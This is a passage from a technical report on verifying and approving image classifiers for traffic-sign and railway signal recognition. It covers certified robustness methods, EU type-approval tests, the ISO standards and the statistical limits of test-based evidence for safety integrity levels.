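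The method divides the rotation range into short intervals, such as 1°. As the picture turns through one interval, the value of each pixel follows a curve. The software calculates the value at a few sample angles and draws one straight line just below these values and another just above. The curve might still cross a line between two samples, so the software moves the lines outwards by a safety margin. Suppose the curve is 0.02 above the lower line at the middle of a 0.1° step, and the gap can't change by more than 0.8 per degree. Within 0.05° of the middle, the gap changes by at most 0.04, so the curve could dip 0.02 below the line. Lowering the line by 0.02 ensures that the curve doesn't go below it anywhere in the step.

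A verifier then carries these limits through the network, layer by layer, to find the range of possible scores for each label. If "stop" always scores between 6 and 9 and every other label between 1 and 4, the proof is complete for that interval. If another label could reach 7, the proof fails. The network may still be right at every angle, because the lowest "stop" score and the highest rival score may not occur at the same angle.

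The width of the intervals can therefore matter as much as the network. For one MNIST network and rotations of up to 30°, Cohen and colleagues certified 86 of 100 pictures with 6° intervals and 98 with 1° intervals. The network classified 98 of the unaltered pictures correctly, so the 12 extra failures with 6° intervals came from the proof method. The network may still classify an uncertified picture correctly.

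The new method makes narrow intervals practical by computing its bounds on a graphics processor. It takes 0.4 seconds per MNIST picture, while DeepG took 211. It is 526 times faster, partly because DeepG could run only on an ordinary processor. On CIFAR-10, the method certified 65% of pictures for rotations of up to 10°, compared with 74% accuracy on unaltered pictures.

Larger problems are still hard. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the method certified 18% of pictures for rotations of up to 5°, using a network without special training. It certified 13.0% over the same range with another network, which its developers had trained to make certification easier and which classified only 26.0% of unaltered pictures correctly. These figures are well below what a driver-assistance system would need, but DeepG couldn't handle this dataset at all.

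### Traffic signs and the verification competition

Developers of such tools have competed every year since 2020 in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Each task consists of a network, a property to prove and a time limit. The property might cover one picture and one limit on how much its pixels may change. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

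*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2025 competition had 25 sets of tasks. The tool α,β-CROWN won in 2025 and again in 2026, when the number of ranked tools rose from seven to 13. It divides a hard problem into smaller cases and computes bounds for each one on a graphics processor. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) still describes neural network verification as an open problem.

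The competition's benchmarks include networks trained on GTSRB, and Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, checked how these respond to camera movement. A camera that turns sideways or tips upwards doesn't just rotate the picture. It also changes the perspective, so that one side of a sign looks smaller than the other. For a flat object, a formula called a homography describes this exactly. The horizontal position of a point changes from $u_0$ to

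$$u = \frac{h_{11}u_0 + h_{12}v_0 + h_{13}}{h_{31}u_0 + h_{32}v_0 + h_{33}},$$

where $v_0$ is its old vertical position and the numbers $h$ depend on the camera's movement. The vertical position has a similar formula. In a plain rotation the denominator is always 1, while here it varies across the picture and produces the perspective.

The researchers used 100 pictures from each dataset. The table shows how many they could certify when the camera turned by any angle from 0° to 5°.

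| Camera movement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll (the picture rotates) | 61 | 69 | 0 |
| Pitch (the camera tips up or down) | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Yaw (the camera turns sideways) | 25 | 7 | 0 |

They also tried moving the camera by up to 1 metre in each of three directions, and again certified no traffic signs. This is far below the rotation scores of 97.6% and 99.5% in BSI's tests, but it doesn't show that the networks fail on every sign. Of the 600 checks (six movements for each of 100 pictures), 178 ran out of time. In others, the verifier may have found a harmful combination of pixel values that lies within the calculated limits but no real camera angle produces. The networks also differ from those BSI tested, and Durand and colleagues point out that the competition's GTSRB networks were already known to withstand even simple pixel attacks poorly.

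The GTSRB results didn't change when the researchers replaced the artificial black border around a rotated picture with a mirrored copy of the picture's edge, so the border probably doesn't explain these networks' poor results.

This kind of verifier gives a definite answer for the pixel limits it receives, but only for small networks. The average verification time was 5,324 seconds for GTSRB and 8 seconds for MNIST. Randomized smoothing scales better because it needs only the network's outputs, but for the same reason its guarantee is only probabilistic.

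The team also tested a pilot-assistance network that detects whether the runway is visible. They could certify only 1% of its test pictures for camera rotations of 1°, so certification is also difficult for networks other than benchmark ones.

### What the guarantees leave out

Each guarantee covers only the image changes its formula describes, and a real camera may produce others. The homography treats everything in the picture as if it lay on one flat surface. This is correct for the whole scene when the camera only rotates. If the camera moves a metre sideways, the houses behind a sign shift by a different amount from the sign, and the proof doesn't cover the resulting picture. Likewise, a proof for uniform brightness changes doesn't cover the patchy light that caused BSI's networks so much trouble.

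The computer that runs the network can also produce results that differ from the formula's. Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, but real hardware rounds every result, and two systems may round differently. If two labels have nearly equal scores, rounding can change which one the network chooses. Until 2026, the competition's judges accepted counterexamples that slightly exceeded the permitted range, so one tool could prove a property while another submitted a valid counterexample to it. The new rules apply the range exactly and check each counterexample with one fixed version of the software. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases may still come out differently on another system. Some tools, including PyRAT from CEA-List, allow for rounding in their proofs.

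A certificate also covers only one picture. A certified accuracy of 30.4% means that the proof succeeded for 152 of 500 test pictures. These proofs don't cover the new signs a car meets on the road. For pictures similar to the test pictures, the percentage is an estimate with a margin of error of about four points. If all the test pictures show clean signs in daylight, the proofs cover only rotated clean signs in daylight.

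Software could instead calculate a certificate for each new picture as it arrives, but that picture may already be tilted or wrongly exposed. The certificate can still cover a brightness error. If a picture is 0.2 too dark and has a radius of 0.5, the correctly exposed version lies within the radius and must get the same answer. This reasoning fails for rotation because rotating a tilted picture back doesn't restore the upright one. Fischer and colleagues therefore calculate limits for all the upright pictures that could have produced the tilted one. Their method gives the guarantee a user would want, but it takes more computing and certifies smaller ranges.

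A proof also requires the tester to specify the change in advance, which is hardest for backgrounds because they have no parameter like an angle. If every background pixel can take any value from 0 to 255, the proof covers all possible backgrounds, including other traffic signs and patterns computed by an attacker, but few networks would be likely to pass. Fading from one background photograph to another gives a single parameter, but the blends in between, such as trees mixed with shop windows, don't occur on real roads.

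A generative network could supply the missing parameters, as Robey's lighting model does for brightness. A verifier can then check a range of the generator's settings. Durand and colleagues describe earlier work of this kind as very efficient. But the proof would cover only the pictures the generator can produce, and somebody would have to show that these resemble real streets.

A classifier that resists one specified change may also resist others, but this is less reliable than a proof. Li and colleagues took classifiers certified against blur, shifts, brightness and contrast changes and tested them on about 20 other corruptions, such as fog and snow, at the strongest level. On ImageNet, the certified classifiers' accuracy was 21.9%, compared with 18.3% for an ordinary network. A network trained with AugMix, a form of data augmentation, reached 25.7%, but the researchers couldn't certify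 any of its answers against the original four changes.

### Failures between the test angles

The guarantees are still useful, because most of these limits apply equally to tests with transformed images. A finite test also depends on a formula, a set of pictures and a choice of changes, and it can miss failures between the tested settings, whereas a proof rules them out.

A proof and a search are most informative together, because the proof gives a lower limit and the search an upper limit on the share of pictures that a classifier gets right under every change in a given range. For the TSS classifiers on ImageNet, these limits were 70.0% and 70.4% for brightness, so a finer search could lower the upper limit by at most 0.4 percentage points. For rotation they were 30.4% and 37.8%. For the 7.4% of pictures in between, the search may have missed a harmful angle, or the proof may be too weak.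 For the competition's traffic-sign networks, the lower limit is 0%, and a high score in a rotation test would still not show how many signs fail at an untested angle.

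## Approval of traffic-sign recognition in road vehicles

Before a carmaker can sell a new model in the EU, a national authority has to approve it, usually after an independent test organisation called a technical service has assessed it. The most specific rules on reading signs concern intelligent speed assistance, which shows the driver the current speed limit and either warns the driver or limits the car's speed when it goes too fast. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) contains the test procedures, which have applied since July 2022. They include a numerical pass mark but no test with altered images.

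### Speed-limit signs in good condition

The rules cover only signs that set or end a speed limit, so stop signs, no-entry signs and warnings about children are not tested. Of the 43 GTSRB classes, eight show a numerical limit and two more end one. An annex to the rules lists the relevant signs for each country, with the limit the car should display. Some signs imply a limit without showing a number. For example, the sign at the entrance to a Belgian town means 50 km/h, and the Czech motorway sign means 130 km/h for a car.

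The car may use a camera, a digital map or signals from roadside equipment. The Commission prefers a combination of camera, satellite positioning and map as the most reliable option.

Two short tests check whether the car recognises individual signs. In the first, the technical service puts up at least three different signs with numbers, including an electronic one, on a test track or a public road. The car's map must not contain their positions, because the test checks whether the car detects temporary limits, such as those at roadworks. The car has to display the right limit for every sign no later than two seconds after passing it. The second test uses at least three signs that imply a limit. The manufacturer only has to supply documents for the other signs in the annex.

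Three signs are a very small sample. A system that misreads one sign in ten has a 73% chance ($0.9^3$) of reading all three correctly.

The signs and the weather also have to be good. The table compares the image changes discussed so far with the conditions in the speed-assistance tests.

| Image change | Treatment in the approval tests |
|---|---|
| Rotation | Clearly tilted or rotated signs don't count in the road test |
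| Stickers, dirt, fading | Signs must be uncovered and free of significant damage |
| Low light | Included, with at least 15% of the road test in darkness |
| Glare | No direct blinding sunlight |
| Fog, heavy rain, snow | Excluded if they affect the visibility of signs |
| Blocked camera | A warning light must come on once the system detects the fault |
| Background | No requirement except a mix of road types |

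The approval tests therefore leave out most of the conditions that the altered images imitate. The main exception is darkness, which the road test reproduces more realistically than a brightness factor does because real headlights shine on real signs. The rules also cover flicker, which caused problems in the FRSign recordings of railway lamps. Electronic speed-limit signs must refresh at least 1,000 times a second so that a camera can capture them properly.

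### A pass mark of 90% over 400 kilometres

The third test is a 400 km drive on public roads. Urban roads, non-urban roads and motorways must each make up at least a quarter of the route. The result is the share of the distance over which the system has the correct limit:

$$TP_D = \frac{d_{\text{correct}}}{d_{\text{total}}} \times 100\%.$$

The car passes if this share is at least 90% overall and at least 80% on each type of road. The technical service may end the drive after 300 km if the result has stayed within 5% over the last 50 km.

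The test measures distance, so its result is a poor guide to how many signs the car misreads. Misreading a limit that applies for 500 metres lowers the result by 0.125 percentage points. A car could make 80 such mistakes, spread over the three road types, and still pass. Missing one motorway sign would lower the result as much as all 80 mistakes if its limit applied for 40 km.

Good motorway results can also make up for poor ones in towns, because the mark is an overall one. Suppose the route has 100 km of urban roads, 100 km of country roads and 200 km of motorway. A car that has the wrong limit for 20 km of the urban roads and 20 km of the country roads, but is always right on the motorway, gets exactly 90% and passes.

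Tilted and partly hidden signs can raise a car's score but not lower it. The technical service leaves them out of the calculation by default, but at the manufacturer's request it may count the stretches where the car read such a sign correctly. For example, a car that is right for 340 of 380 counted km scores 89.5% and fails. Adding 20 km where it correctly read tilted signs brings it to 360 of 400 km, or 90%, and it passes.

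The rules mention machine learning once. Before the tests, any car may drive up to 100 km to calibrate its sensors, and a car that relies on machine learning may drive further if reasonable. None of this driving may be on the test route. This is probably to prevent a system from doing well by remembering the route, which is also the reason for keeping FRSign's video sequences together.

A 90% mark is easier to accept here than in a driverless car, because the driver is still responsible for the speed and can override the system or switch it off.

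### Where altered images could count as evidence

Altered images could still play a part in approval. If the technical service agrees, the manufacturer may replace the short track tests with a laboratory procedure shown to be equivalent. Showing signs on a screen to the car's real camera might qualify, but feeding altered GTSRB pictures straight into the classifier probably wouldn't, because this bypasses the lens and the detector that finds the sign.

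A 400 km drive can't cover the whole EU, so the manufacturer also has to identify challenging situations in the member states and explain in its documentation how the system copes with them. The technical service then judges whether the manufacturer has taken reasonable and adequate steps. A transformation test would fit well in this documentation, but no manufacturer has to run one.

The manufacturer also has to ensure that the system stays reliable for at least 14 years after the car is built. A lens can become scratched or cloudy in that time, so tests with simulated camera faults like those of Atif and colleagues could be useful evidence.

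### Fully automated vehicles

A fully automated vehicle has no driver to correct a misread sign. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) therefore covers a wider range of conditions. Its definition of operational safety includes hazards from missed detections and from disturbances such as fog, rain, shadows and sunlight. Its critical scenarios include heavy rain and low sun that dazzles a camera. Under the regulation, risk is unreasonable if it is higher than for a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service and situation.

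The manufacturer describes the operational design domain, selects scenarios and supplies its acceptance criteria with evidence that the system meets them. Sign reading matters because the vehicle has to obey traffic rules, but the regulation assesses the driving system as a whole. *Tests and Audit Requirements*, a report by Régnier, Girard-Satabin and colleagues from a French research project on automated vehicles, notes that none of the regulation's performance requirements refers to an AI component. The report includes metamorphic testing among its own methods for covering enough test cases.

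So far, manufacturers have been able to register only 1,500 of these vehicles of each type per year under the small-series scheme. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added requirements for automated valet parking, the first use for which the European Commission intends to lift this limit. A misread speed limit matters much less at parking speeds than on a public road.

In June 2026, a United Nations forum voted for an international regulation on automated driving systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) explains that a system will have to be at least as safe as a competent human driver, and that the manufacturer will have to support its safety case with simulations, track tests and drives on real roads. According to a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, the regulation is still a draft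 and will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the participating countries and organisations object.

### Finding triggering conditions with ISO 21448

These regulations leave manufacturers to produce much of the evidence, and industry standards describe how to do so. ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for cars, covers hazards caused by faults, such as a broken sensor. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that can arise even when every component works as designed, such as a network misreading a half-shaded 30 sign. A triggering condition is a circumstance that exposes a weakness in the design, such as the shadow across the sign.

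The standard distinguishes hazardous scenarios that developers know about from those they don't, and requires them to make both groups small enough. A transformation test helps find the unknown ones. If a network often fails when software darkens half of a sign, the developer has a possible triggering condition and can look for photographs of real half-shaded signs to confirm it. The developer can then add such photographs to the training data, check the camera's reading against a map, or restrict the operational design domain.

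The developer also has to estimate how often the condition will cause harm on the road. A simple estimate is

$$\text{hazardous errors per km} = n \times p_c \times p_e \times p_h,$$

where $n$ is the number of signs per kilometre, $p_c$ the share of signs with the condition, $p_e$ the probability of an error under that condition, and $p_h$ the probability that an error creates a hazard. With one sign per kilometre, 1% of signs half-shaded, a 40% error rate and a 5% chance of a hazard, the result is 0.0002, or one hazardous error every 5,000 km. (These figures are invented.)

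A transformation test can supply only $p_e$, and the altered images must resemble real shadows in pattern and strength. BSI's failure rate for patchy light would overestimate $p_e$, because it reflects the worst pattern for each sign. The other three numbers have to come from traffic data and an analysis of the vehicle. ISO 21448 sets no numerical pass mark for image recognition, so the manufacturer has to choose a target for the remaining risk and justify it.

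### ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/IEC 24029

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends the approach of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI in road vehicles. Its topics include data requirements and the argument that an AI component is safe enough.

Suppose a manufacturer expects its cars to encounter signs tilted by up to 10°. The network must then be able to recognise these signs, and the training and test data must include them. If a rotation test finds that errors begin at 6°, the manufacturer needs more pictures of signs tilted by 6° to 10°. After retraining, the rotation test can support a narrow claim in the safety case, such as "tilts of up to 10° do not noticeably increase the error rate". The manufacturer would also need evidence that rotated pictures are a fair substitute for photographs of tilted signs. ISO/PAS 8800 sets no pass mark for rotation tests.

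The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks in any field. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, surveys statistical methods, such as counting errors on rotated test images, as well as formal and empirical methods. Part 2, from 2023, explains how to use formal methods, which include the proofs of certified robustness in the previous section. The series can help a tester define the property, the range and the measure clearly enough for someone else to repeat the test, but it doesn't specify what share of traffic signs a network must recognise correctly.

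### How the AI Act applies to cars and trains

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 sets a general robustness requirement for high-risk AI systems, without giving figures. These systems need an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act doesn't apply directly to a sign reader in a car or a signal reader on a train. Under Article 2(2), most of the Act doesn't apply to high-risk AI in products covered by the EU laws listed in Section B of Annex I. These include the laws on vehicle approval and general vehicle safety, and the directive on the interoperability of the railway system.

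The Act instead changes the vehicle and railway laws. When the Commission adopts certain further rules on AI safety components under those laws, it must take into account the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15. A robustness requirement for sign or signal readers would therefore come from vehicle or railway rules. The speed-assistance tests date from 2021, before the Act existed.

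Annex III lists AI safety components in the management and operation of road traffic as a high-risk use. This could include software that sets variable speed limits on a motorway, but it wouldn't include the software in a car that reads those limits. The entry doesn't mention rail traffic.

In July 2026, an amending law known as the Omnibus postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as road-traffic management, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I. The second date matters for products in Section A of that annex, such as lifts, but has little direct effect on cars and trains.

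### The 2023 audit and the approval tests

The trial audit by Alagarswamy and colleagues gives an idea of what a robustness requirement could look like. They derived their requirements mainly from existing safety and security standards and graded each by the risk levels in ISO 26262, which run from A (lowest) to D. They chose a traffic-sign assistant from ten uses of AI in cars, partly because it was simple and needed few resources. They rated its safety relevance as low because it only informs the driver, but thought it might fall under level A if its output also helped to control the car's speed.

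The classifier was about 79% accurate in simulated rain, below the audit's 90% threshold. The speed-assistance tests also use a 90% threshold, but it applies to the share of distance driven in good visibility. These tests exclude heavy rain that affects the visibility of signs, so a car could pass the approval tests with a classifier that fails the audit.

As in the background tests, the network could fail badly on some classes without the average showing it. The audit used 2,580 rainy pictures, which is exactly 60 for each of the 43 GTSRB classes. If the team chose 60 from each class, a network that got 34 classes completely right and the other nine completely wrong would also score 79%. Setting a separate limit for each class would require more pictures, because the margin of error with 60 pictures is about ten percentage points at an accuracy of 79%.

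The classifier passed the requirement on explanations because heat maps for 60 pictures per class showed that it relied mainly on the centre of the picture. This is weak evidence that it uses the sign's digits or symbol, since the sign is nearly always in the centre of GTSRB pictures.

### Compulsory robustness criteria or road tests

Alagarswamy and colleagues argue that the lack of accepted rules for testing AI is a problem for manufacturers, auditors and regulators, and may reduce users' trust. BSI had already called for compulsory checks after its own traffic-sign tests. The best argument for such criteria is that a road test meets too few difficult signs. Suppose a car passes one sign per kilometre and one in 200 is tilted by more than 10°. A 400 km drive then includes about two tilted signs, even if the technical service counts them. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate on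 tilted signs is below 10%, the car would have to read 29 of them without a mistake, because

$$0.9^{29} \approx 0.047.$$

That would take about 5,800 km. Software can rotate 29 pictures in a moment and repeat the test after every update.

One argument for road tests is that they check the whole car, which is what drivers and other road users depend on. A map or a second camera frame may correct the classifier's mistake, and a robust classifier is useless if the detector misses the sign. A compulsory score for image classifiers would also be hard to apply to a car that gets speed limits from a map. Developers might train specifically for the listed changes, and in the camera-fault study, training on some faults sometimes helped very little with others. Regulators would also have to specify the exact formula for each change, because nominal levels aren't comparable between programs.

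These objections are good reasons not to make a robustness score the pass mark for a car, but they don't justify leaving tilted and dirty signs out of the approval tests. The technical service already puts up signs for the track test, so it could tilt one by 10° and put a sticker on another. This would test the whole car under difficult conditions, with no doubt about whether the images are realistic. Transformation tests could help choose those conditions, and the manufacturer could report their results in the documentation it already has to provide.

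The current rules allow track tests under other conditions only if the manufacturer wants them and the technical service agrees. This may be tolerable for speed assistance, because a driver can ignore a wrong limit. The case for making such tests compulsory is stronger for driverless vehicles whose operational design domain includes tilted, dirty or half-shaded signs.

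## Approval of railway perception

Railway rules set no pass mark comparable to the 90% for speed-limit signs. A company whose software recognises signals or monitors the track has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, and for the strictest functions the target is less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. Image tests alone can't demonstrate such a low rate, so researchers have looked for other arguments that these tests can support.

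### Machine learning in the rail standards

In the EU, the European Union Agency for Railways or a national safety authority decides whether a new type of train may enter service. Tagiew and Balaji (2025) conclude in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* that camera software would count as on-board signalling equipment, whose technical rules require a risk assessment under Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013. The applicant can justify a risk by following codes of practice, comparing the system with a similar one that has an acceptable safety record, or estimating the risk explicitly.

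The codes of practice include a family of European standards, which *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) lists in its overview of rail approval.

| Document | Subject | Position on machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| EN 50126 | Safety and reliability over a system's whole life | No specific process for it |
| EN 50128 | Software for control and protection | Lists AI only for correcting faults, and doesn't recommend it for SIL 1 to 4 |
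| EN 50716 | Successor to EN 50128 | Has an entry in a table of techniques and an explanatory annex |
| EN 50129 | Safety case for signalling electronics | No method for judging a trained network |
| Regulation 402/2013 | Risk assessment | No separate rule |

CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), better known as EN 50716, also replaced EN 50657, the standard for software on board trains. The Austrian edition, CENELEC's *Bahnanwendungen* (2023), allows developers to use the older standards until 30 October 2026.

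CENELEC's *Railway Applications*, a draft amendment to EN 50716, went out for comment in April 2026. It adds guidance on machine learning but no new requirements. Its working group considers it too early to relax the provisions for safety functions, because the methods for checking trained networks are still immature. Much of the new text covers tools that help programmers, such as code and test-case generators.

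The draft also explains why trained networks fit the standard badly. Engineers normally break a requirement such as "stop at a red signal" into smaller requirements until each one belongs to a piece of software they can test. A trained network has no separate piece of software for red lamps, and its training images probably don't represent every possible input, so engineers can't easily show how much their tests have covered. If a network performs a function with a SIL, the ordinary requirements still apply to the software that defines and trains it.

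*Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (Zeller, Waschulzik et al., 2023) found no safety standard that described how to develop a safety-critical system with machine learning. *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems*, a survey from October 2026, still found no standard approval route for deep learning in railways.

### From test images to failures per hour

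The rail standards link each SIL to a range of tolerable rates for dangerous failures. For SIL 4, the range is from $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ per hour, and each lower level allows ten times as many failures. Picard and colleagues put signal reading at SIL 4.

Suppose a signal classifier makes no errors on 12,630 independent images, the size of the GTSRB test set. If its true error rate is $p$, the probability of such a perfect result is $(1-p)^{12{,}630}$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still compatible with the test at 95% confidence:

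$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/12{,}630} \approx \frac{3}{12{,}630} \approx 0.024\%.$$

A train travelling at 100 km/h on a line with a signal every 2 km passes 50 signals an hour. If the software makes one decision per signal, the upper limit on its errors is

$$50 \times 0.00024 \approx 0.012 \text{ per hour},$$

or one error every 84 hours. This is 1.2 million times the upper end of the SIL 4 range. Not every error is dangerous, since a green light misread as red only delays the train. But even if only one error in 100 were dangerous, the limit would still be 12,000 times too high.

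The true error rate may be far lower than 0.024%, but this test can't show it. Showing that the classifier makes fewer than $10^{-8}$ errors per hour would require testing it on 15 billion independent images without an error. At 50 signals an hour, collecting them would take 300 million hours of driving.

This comparison simplifies how the standards work. They use failure rates mainly for random hardware faults, such as a broken component. They address software errors, which recur whenever the same conditions do, by prescribing development methods. A network's misreading is like a software error in this respect, but the prescribed methods were not designed for trained networks. The calculation therefore shows how little a perfect test result can prove, but it isn't a formal SIL assessment.

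### A thousand rotations of one photograph

Rotating each of the 12,630 images to 1,000 angles would produce 12.6 million test cases. These wouldn't be independent, but even if they were, a perfect result would only lower the limit on the hourly error rate to about 0.000012, which is 1,200 times too high for SIL 4.

Suppose one signal in 5,000 has a faded red lens that the network reads as yellow. The probability that none of 12,630 randomly chosen signals has this fault is

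$$\left(1-\frac{1}{5{,}000}\right)^{12{,}630} \approx 8\%.$$

If the test set contains no image of a faded lens, rotating its images won't add one. The probability of missing the fault stays at 8% however many angles the tester uses.

Statisticians can estimate how much information related test cases provide. If $m$ copies of an image have a correlation of $\rho$ between their errors, they are worth about

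$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent cases when the tester estimates an average error rate. With 1,000 rotations and a correlation of 0.5, this is 2.0. Adding more angles would hardly change it.

A robustness certificate for rotation covers infinitely many angles, so counting each angle as a trial would reduce the upper limit on the error rate to zero after a single photograph. Estimating how often a network will fail to recognise a signal requires images of new signals, because rotating an existing image only tests how well the network handles tilt.

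### The safe.trAIn safety case

Engineers can instead argue that they have found and controlled the specific ways a network might fail. In *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this approach on a track detector from safe.trAIn, the German project on driverless regional trains. They start with a list of known weaknesses, such as wrong labels, unrealistic artificial images and lack of robustness. For each weakness they set goals, each with a requirement that an assessor can mark as met or not met.

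For lack of robustness, they exclude deliberate attacks because the project's risk analysis rated them as very unlikely. They then list the natural disturbances in the train's operational design domain:

- sensor noise and poor lighting
- dust, droplets and defects on the lens
- bad weather
- partly hidden objects and geometric changes

Engineers imitate these conditions by altering real photographs, then measure the mean overlap (mIoU) between the network's track masks and the correct ones. For every condition $i$, the result has to satisfy

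$$\text{mIoU}(D_i) \geq v_i,$$

where $D_i$ is the set of altered images and $v_i$ is the threshold. The engineers also have to look for weaknesses that nobody put on the list.

Transformation tests are used most directly here, as evidence in the safety case. The approach also checks whether artificial images are good substitutes for real ones, by requiring that the differences in mIoU and in the network's internal signals each stay below a limit. Comparing the signals is useful because a network can have similar average scores on both kinds of image but fail in different ways. For example, it could score 0.70 on real night photographs and 0.72 on darkened daytime ones, yet miss distant track in the first set and nearby track in the second.

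The published example contains no measurements or threshold values. Schnitzer and colleagues want a team of safety, AI and railway experts to set each threshold according to how likely and severe the condition is. They warn that fixed limits for a single component can create false confidence, and they don't claim that their example provides enough evidence for approval.

The main gap is the lack of a clear link between the overlap score (mIoU) and the risk of an accident. Engineers will find it hard to judge an mIoU of 0.80 in fog unless they know how much undetected track the rest of the system can tolerate. Testing each condition separately would also miss failures like those that Otte and colleagues found by combining disturbances.

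The wider safe.trAIn process has later stages that could catch some of these failures. Zeller and colleagues describe testing the network alone, then the complete software in simulation, and then the software with the train's computers and sensors. In the first field tests, the software runs in "shadow mode", processing what the sensors record without controlling the train. An independent assessor examines the evidence before the train enters service. Engineers expect to retrain the network repeatedly and reassess the system each time.

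### Redundant cameras and common causes

Combining several imperfect detectors can greatly reduce the calculated risk. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) applies this idea to driverless freight trains travelling at up to 120 km/h. It sets a limit of $10^{-7}$ dangerous failures per hour, which corresponds to SIL 3, because a freight train carries fewer people than a passenger train.

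The basic module has two cameras. A neural network analyses the images from one, and conventional image-processing software analyses those from the other. The module reports an obstacle if either the network or the conventional software detects one. The complete system has three such modules, and the train brakes unless all three report that the track is clear.

The calculation assumes that each channel misses 4% of obstacles and that an obstacle or a badly degraded image occurs twice a day. If the failures are independent, the miss rates multiply.

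| System | Probability of a miss | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 4% | $3.3 \times 10^{-3}$ |
| One module, two channels | 0.16% | $1.3 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| Three modules, six channels | $4.1 \times 10^{-9}$ | $3.4 \times 10^{-10}$ |

The paper gives $6 \times 10^{-5}$ for one module, which doesn't match its inputs. With six channels, the result is almost 300 times better than the SIL 3 limit. Adding channels also causes more false alarms, because any channel can stop the train. If each had a 1% chance of a false alarm at a given moment, the chance of a false alarm from at least one of the six would be about 6%.

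The result depends almost entirely on independence. Gleirscher and colleagues recognise that fog, snow and sandstorms can affect all the cameras at once. They expect at least one camera to detect that its images have become shapeless or noisy, and the train would then stop.

Darkness is a harder case that they don't discuss. Headlights still show the nearby rails, so the image has recognisable shapes and the camera may not report a fault. But a dark object farther away may be invisible to every camera. If all six channels fail together in a share $c$ of cases, the hazard rate becomes approximately

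$$\frac{2}{24}\left(c + 0.0016^3\right).$$

To stay below $10^{-7}$ per hour, $c$ must be less than about one in 830,000. If darkness made all the cameras miss one obstacle in 100, the rate would be more than 8,000 times the limit. Adding more cameras of the same kind wouldn't help much. Radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser light, could help because neither needs daylight. Gleirscher and colleagues suggest adding both to reduce the risk further.

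A proposed check for independence between two channels identifies the pixels that mattered most to each and tests whether the two patterns are statistically related. This could reveal channels that analyse images in the same way. But channels that rely on different parts of an object can still both fail when the whole object is too dark, so unrelated patterns don't prove that the failures are independent.

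They also propose a statistical method for finding types of obstacle that a network always misses. It divides the obstacle images that the network recognises into classes, then uses repeated random samples to judge whether another, unrecognised class exists. However, an unrecognised type that makes up one in a million obstacles has a 5% chance of not appearing in 3 million independent images. The method can guide the tests, but they still need very large samples.

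Transformation tests can show that channels are not independent. Suppose one channel misses 20% of obstacles in darkened images and the other misses 30%. If their failures were independent, both would miss the same 6% of obstacles, so a joint miss rate of 18% would disprove independence. A joint rate of 6% would be encouraging, but it couldn't show that simultaneous failures are as rare as one in 830,000.

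EN 50129 accepts redundancy as an argument only against random hardware faults, so the calculation isn't enough for approval under the existing rail standards. In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) suggest using ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, for the perception software and the rail standards for the rest. They conclude that driverless freight and metro trains could gain approval this way, but high-speed passenger trains could not. Their conclusion seems too optimistic for trains that rely only on cameras, unless the operator can rule out common failures in the dark.

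### Comparison with human drivers

Regulation 402/2013 allows a company to compare its system with an existing one, and Tagiew and Balaji argue that a human driver can serve as the reference. The system and its reference must have similar functions and interfaces and work under similar conditions. According to Tagiew and Balaji, experts agree that an ordinary colour camera is similar enough to the human eye.

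This comparison could greatly reduce the number of tests required. For example, if drivers missed one obstacle in 100, a system that detected all of 300 independent obstacles would show with 95% confidence that it misses obstacles no more often than drivers do. Signals would need more tests if drivers rarely misread them. If drivers misread one signal in 100,000, the system would have to read 300,000 signals without an error.

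Good data on drivers are scarce, so Tagiew and Balaji published 711 measurements from 43 qualified drivers in two simulators. The drivers sounded the horn when they saw an orange or brown cube on or near the track. The experiments varied the speed from 40 to 160 km/h, the size of the cube (90 or 180 cm), its contrast and the train protection system. For each response, the dataset contains the reaction time, the distance to the cube and the time left before the train would have reached it.

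The cleaned data and the project report do not include the number of cubes the drivers missed. Missed cubes have no reaction time and are left out of the average, so the reaction times may make drivers look better than they are. The drivers also knew that cubes would appear and saw several in each session. On a real journey, obstacles are much rarer and a driver may be less alert.

Tagiew and Balaji also collected results from earlier field experiments in Germany. The table shows the median distance at which people detected an object.

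| Object | Daylight | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 240 m | Under 60 m |
| Person in a safety jacket | 400 m | Under 60 m |
| Car | 300 m | Under 60 m |
| 2 m² panel, 8% contrast | 500 m | Under 60 m |
| 0.4 m² panel, 30% contrast | Over 750 m | 60 m |

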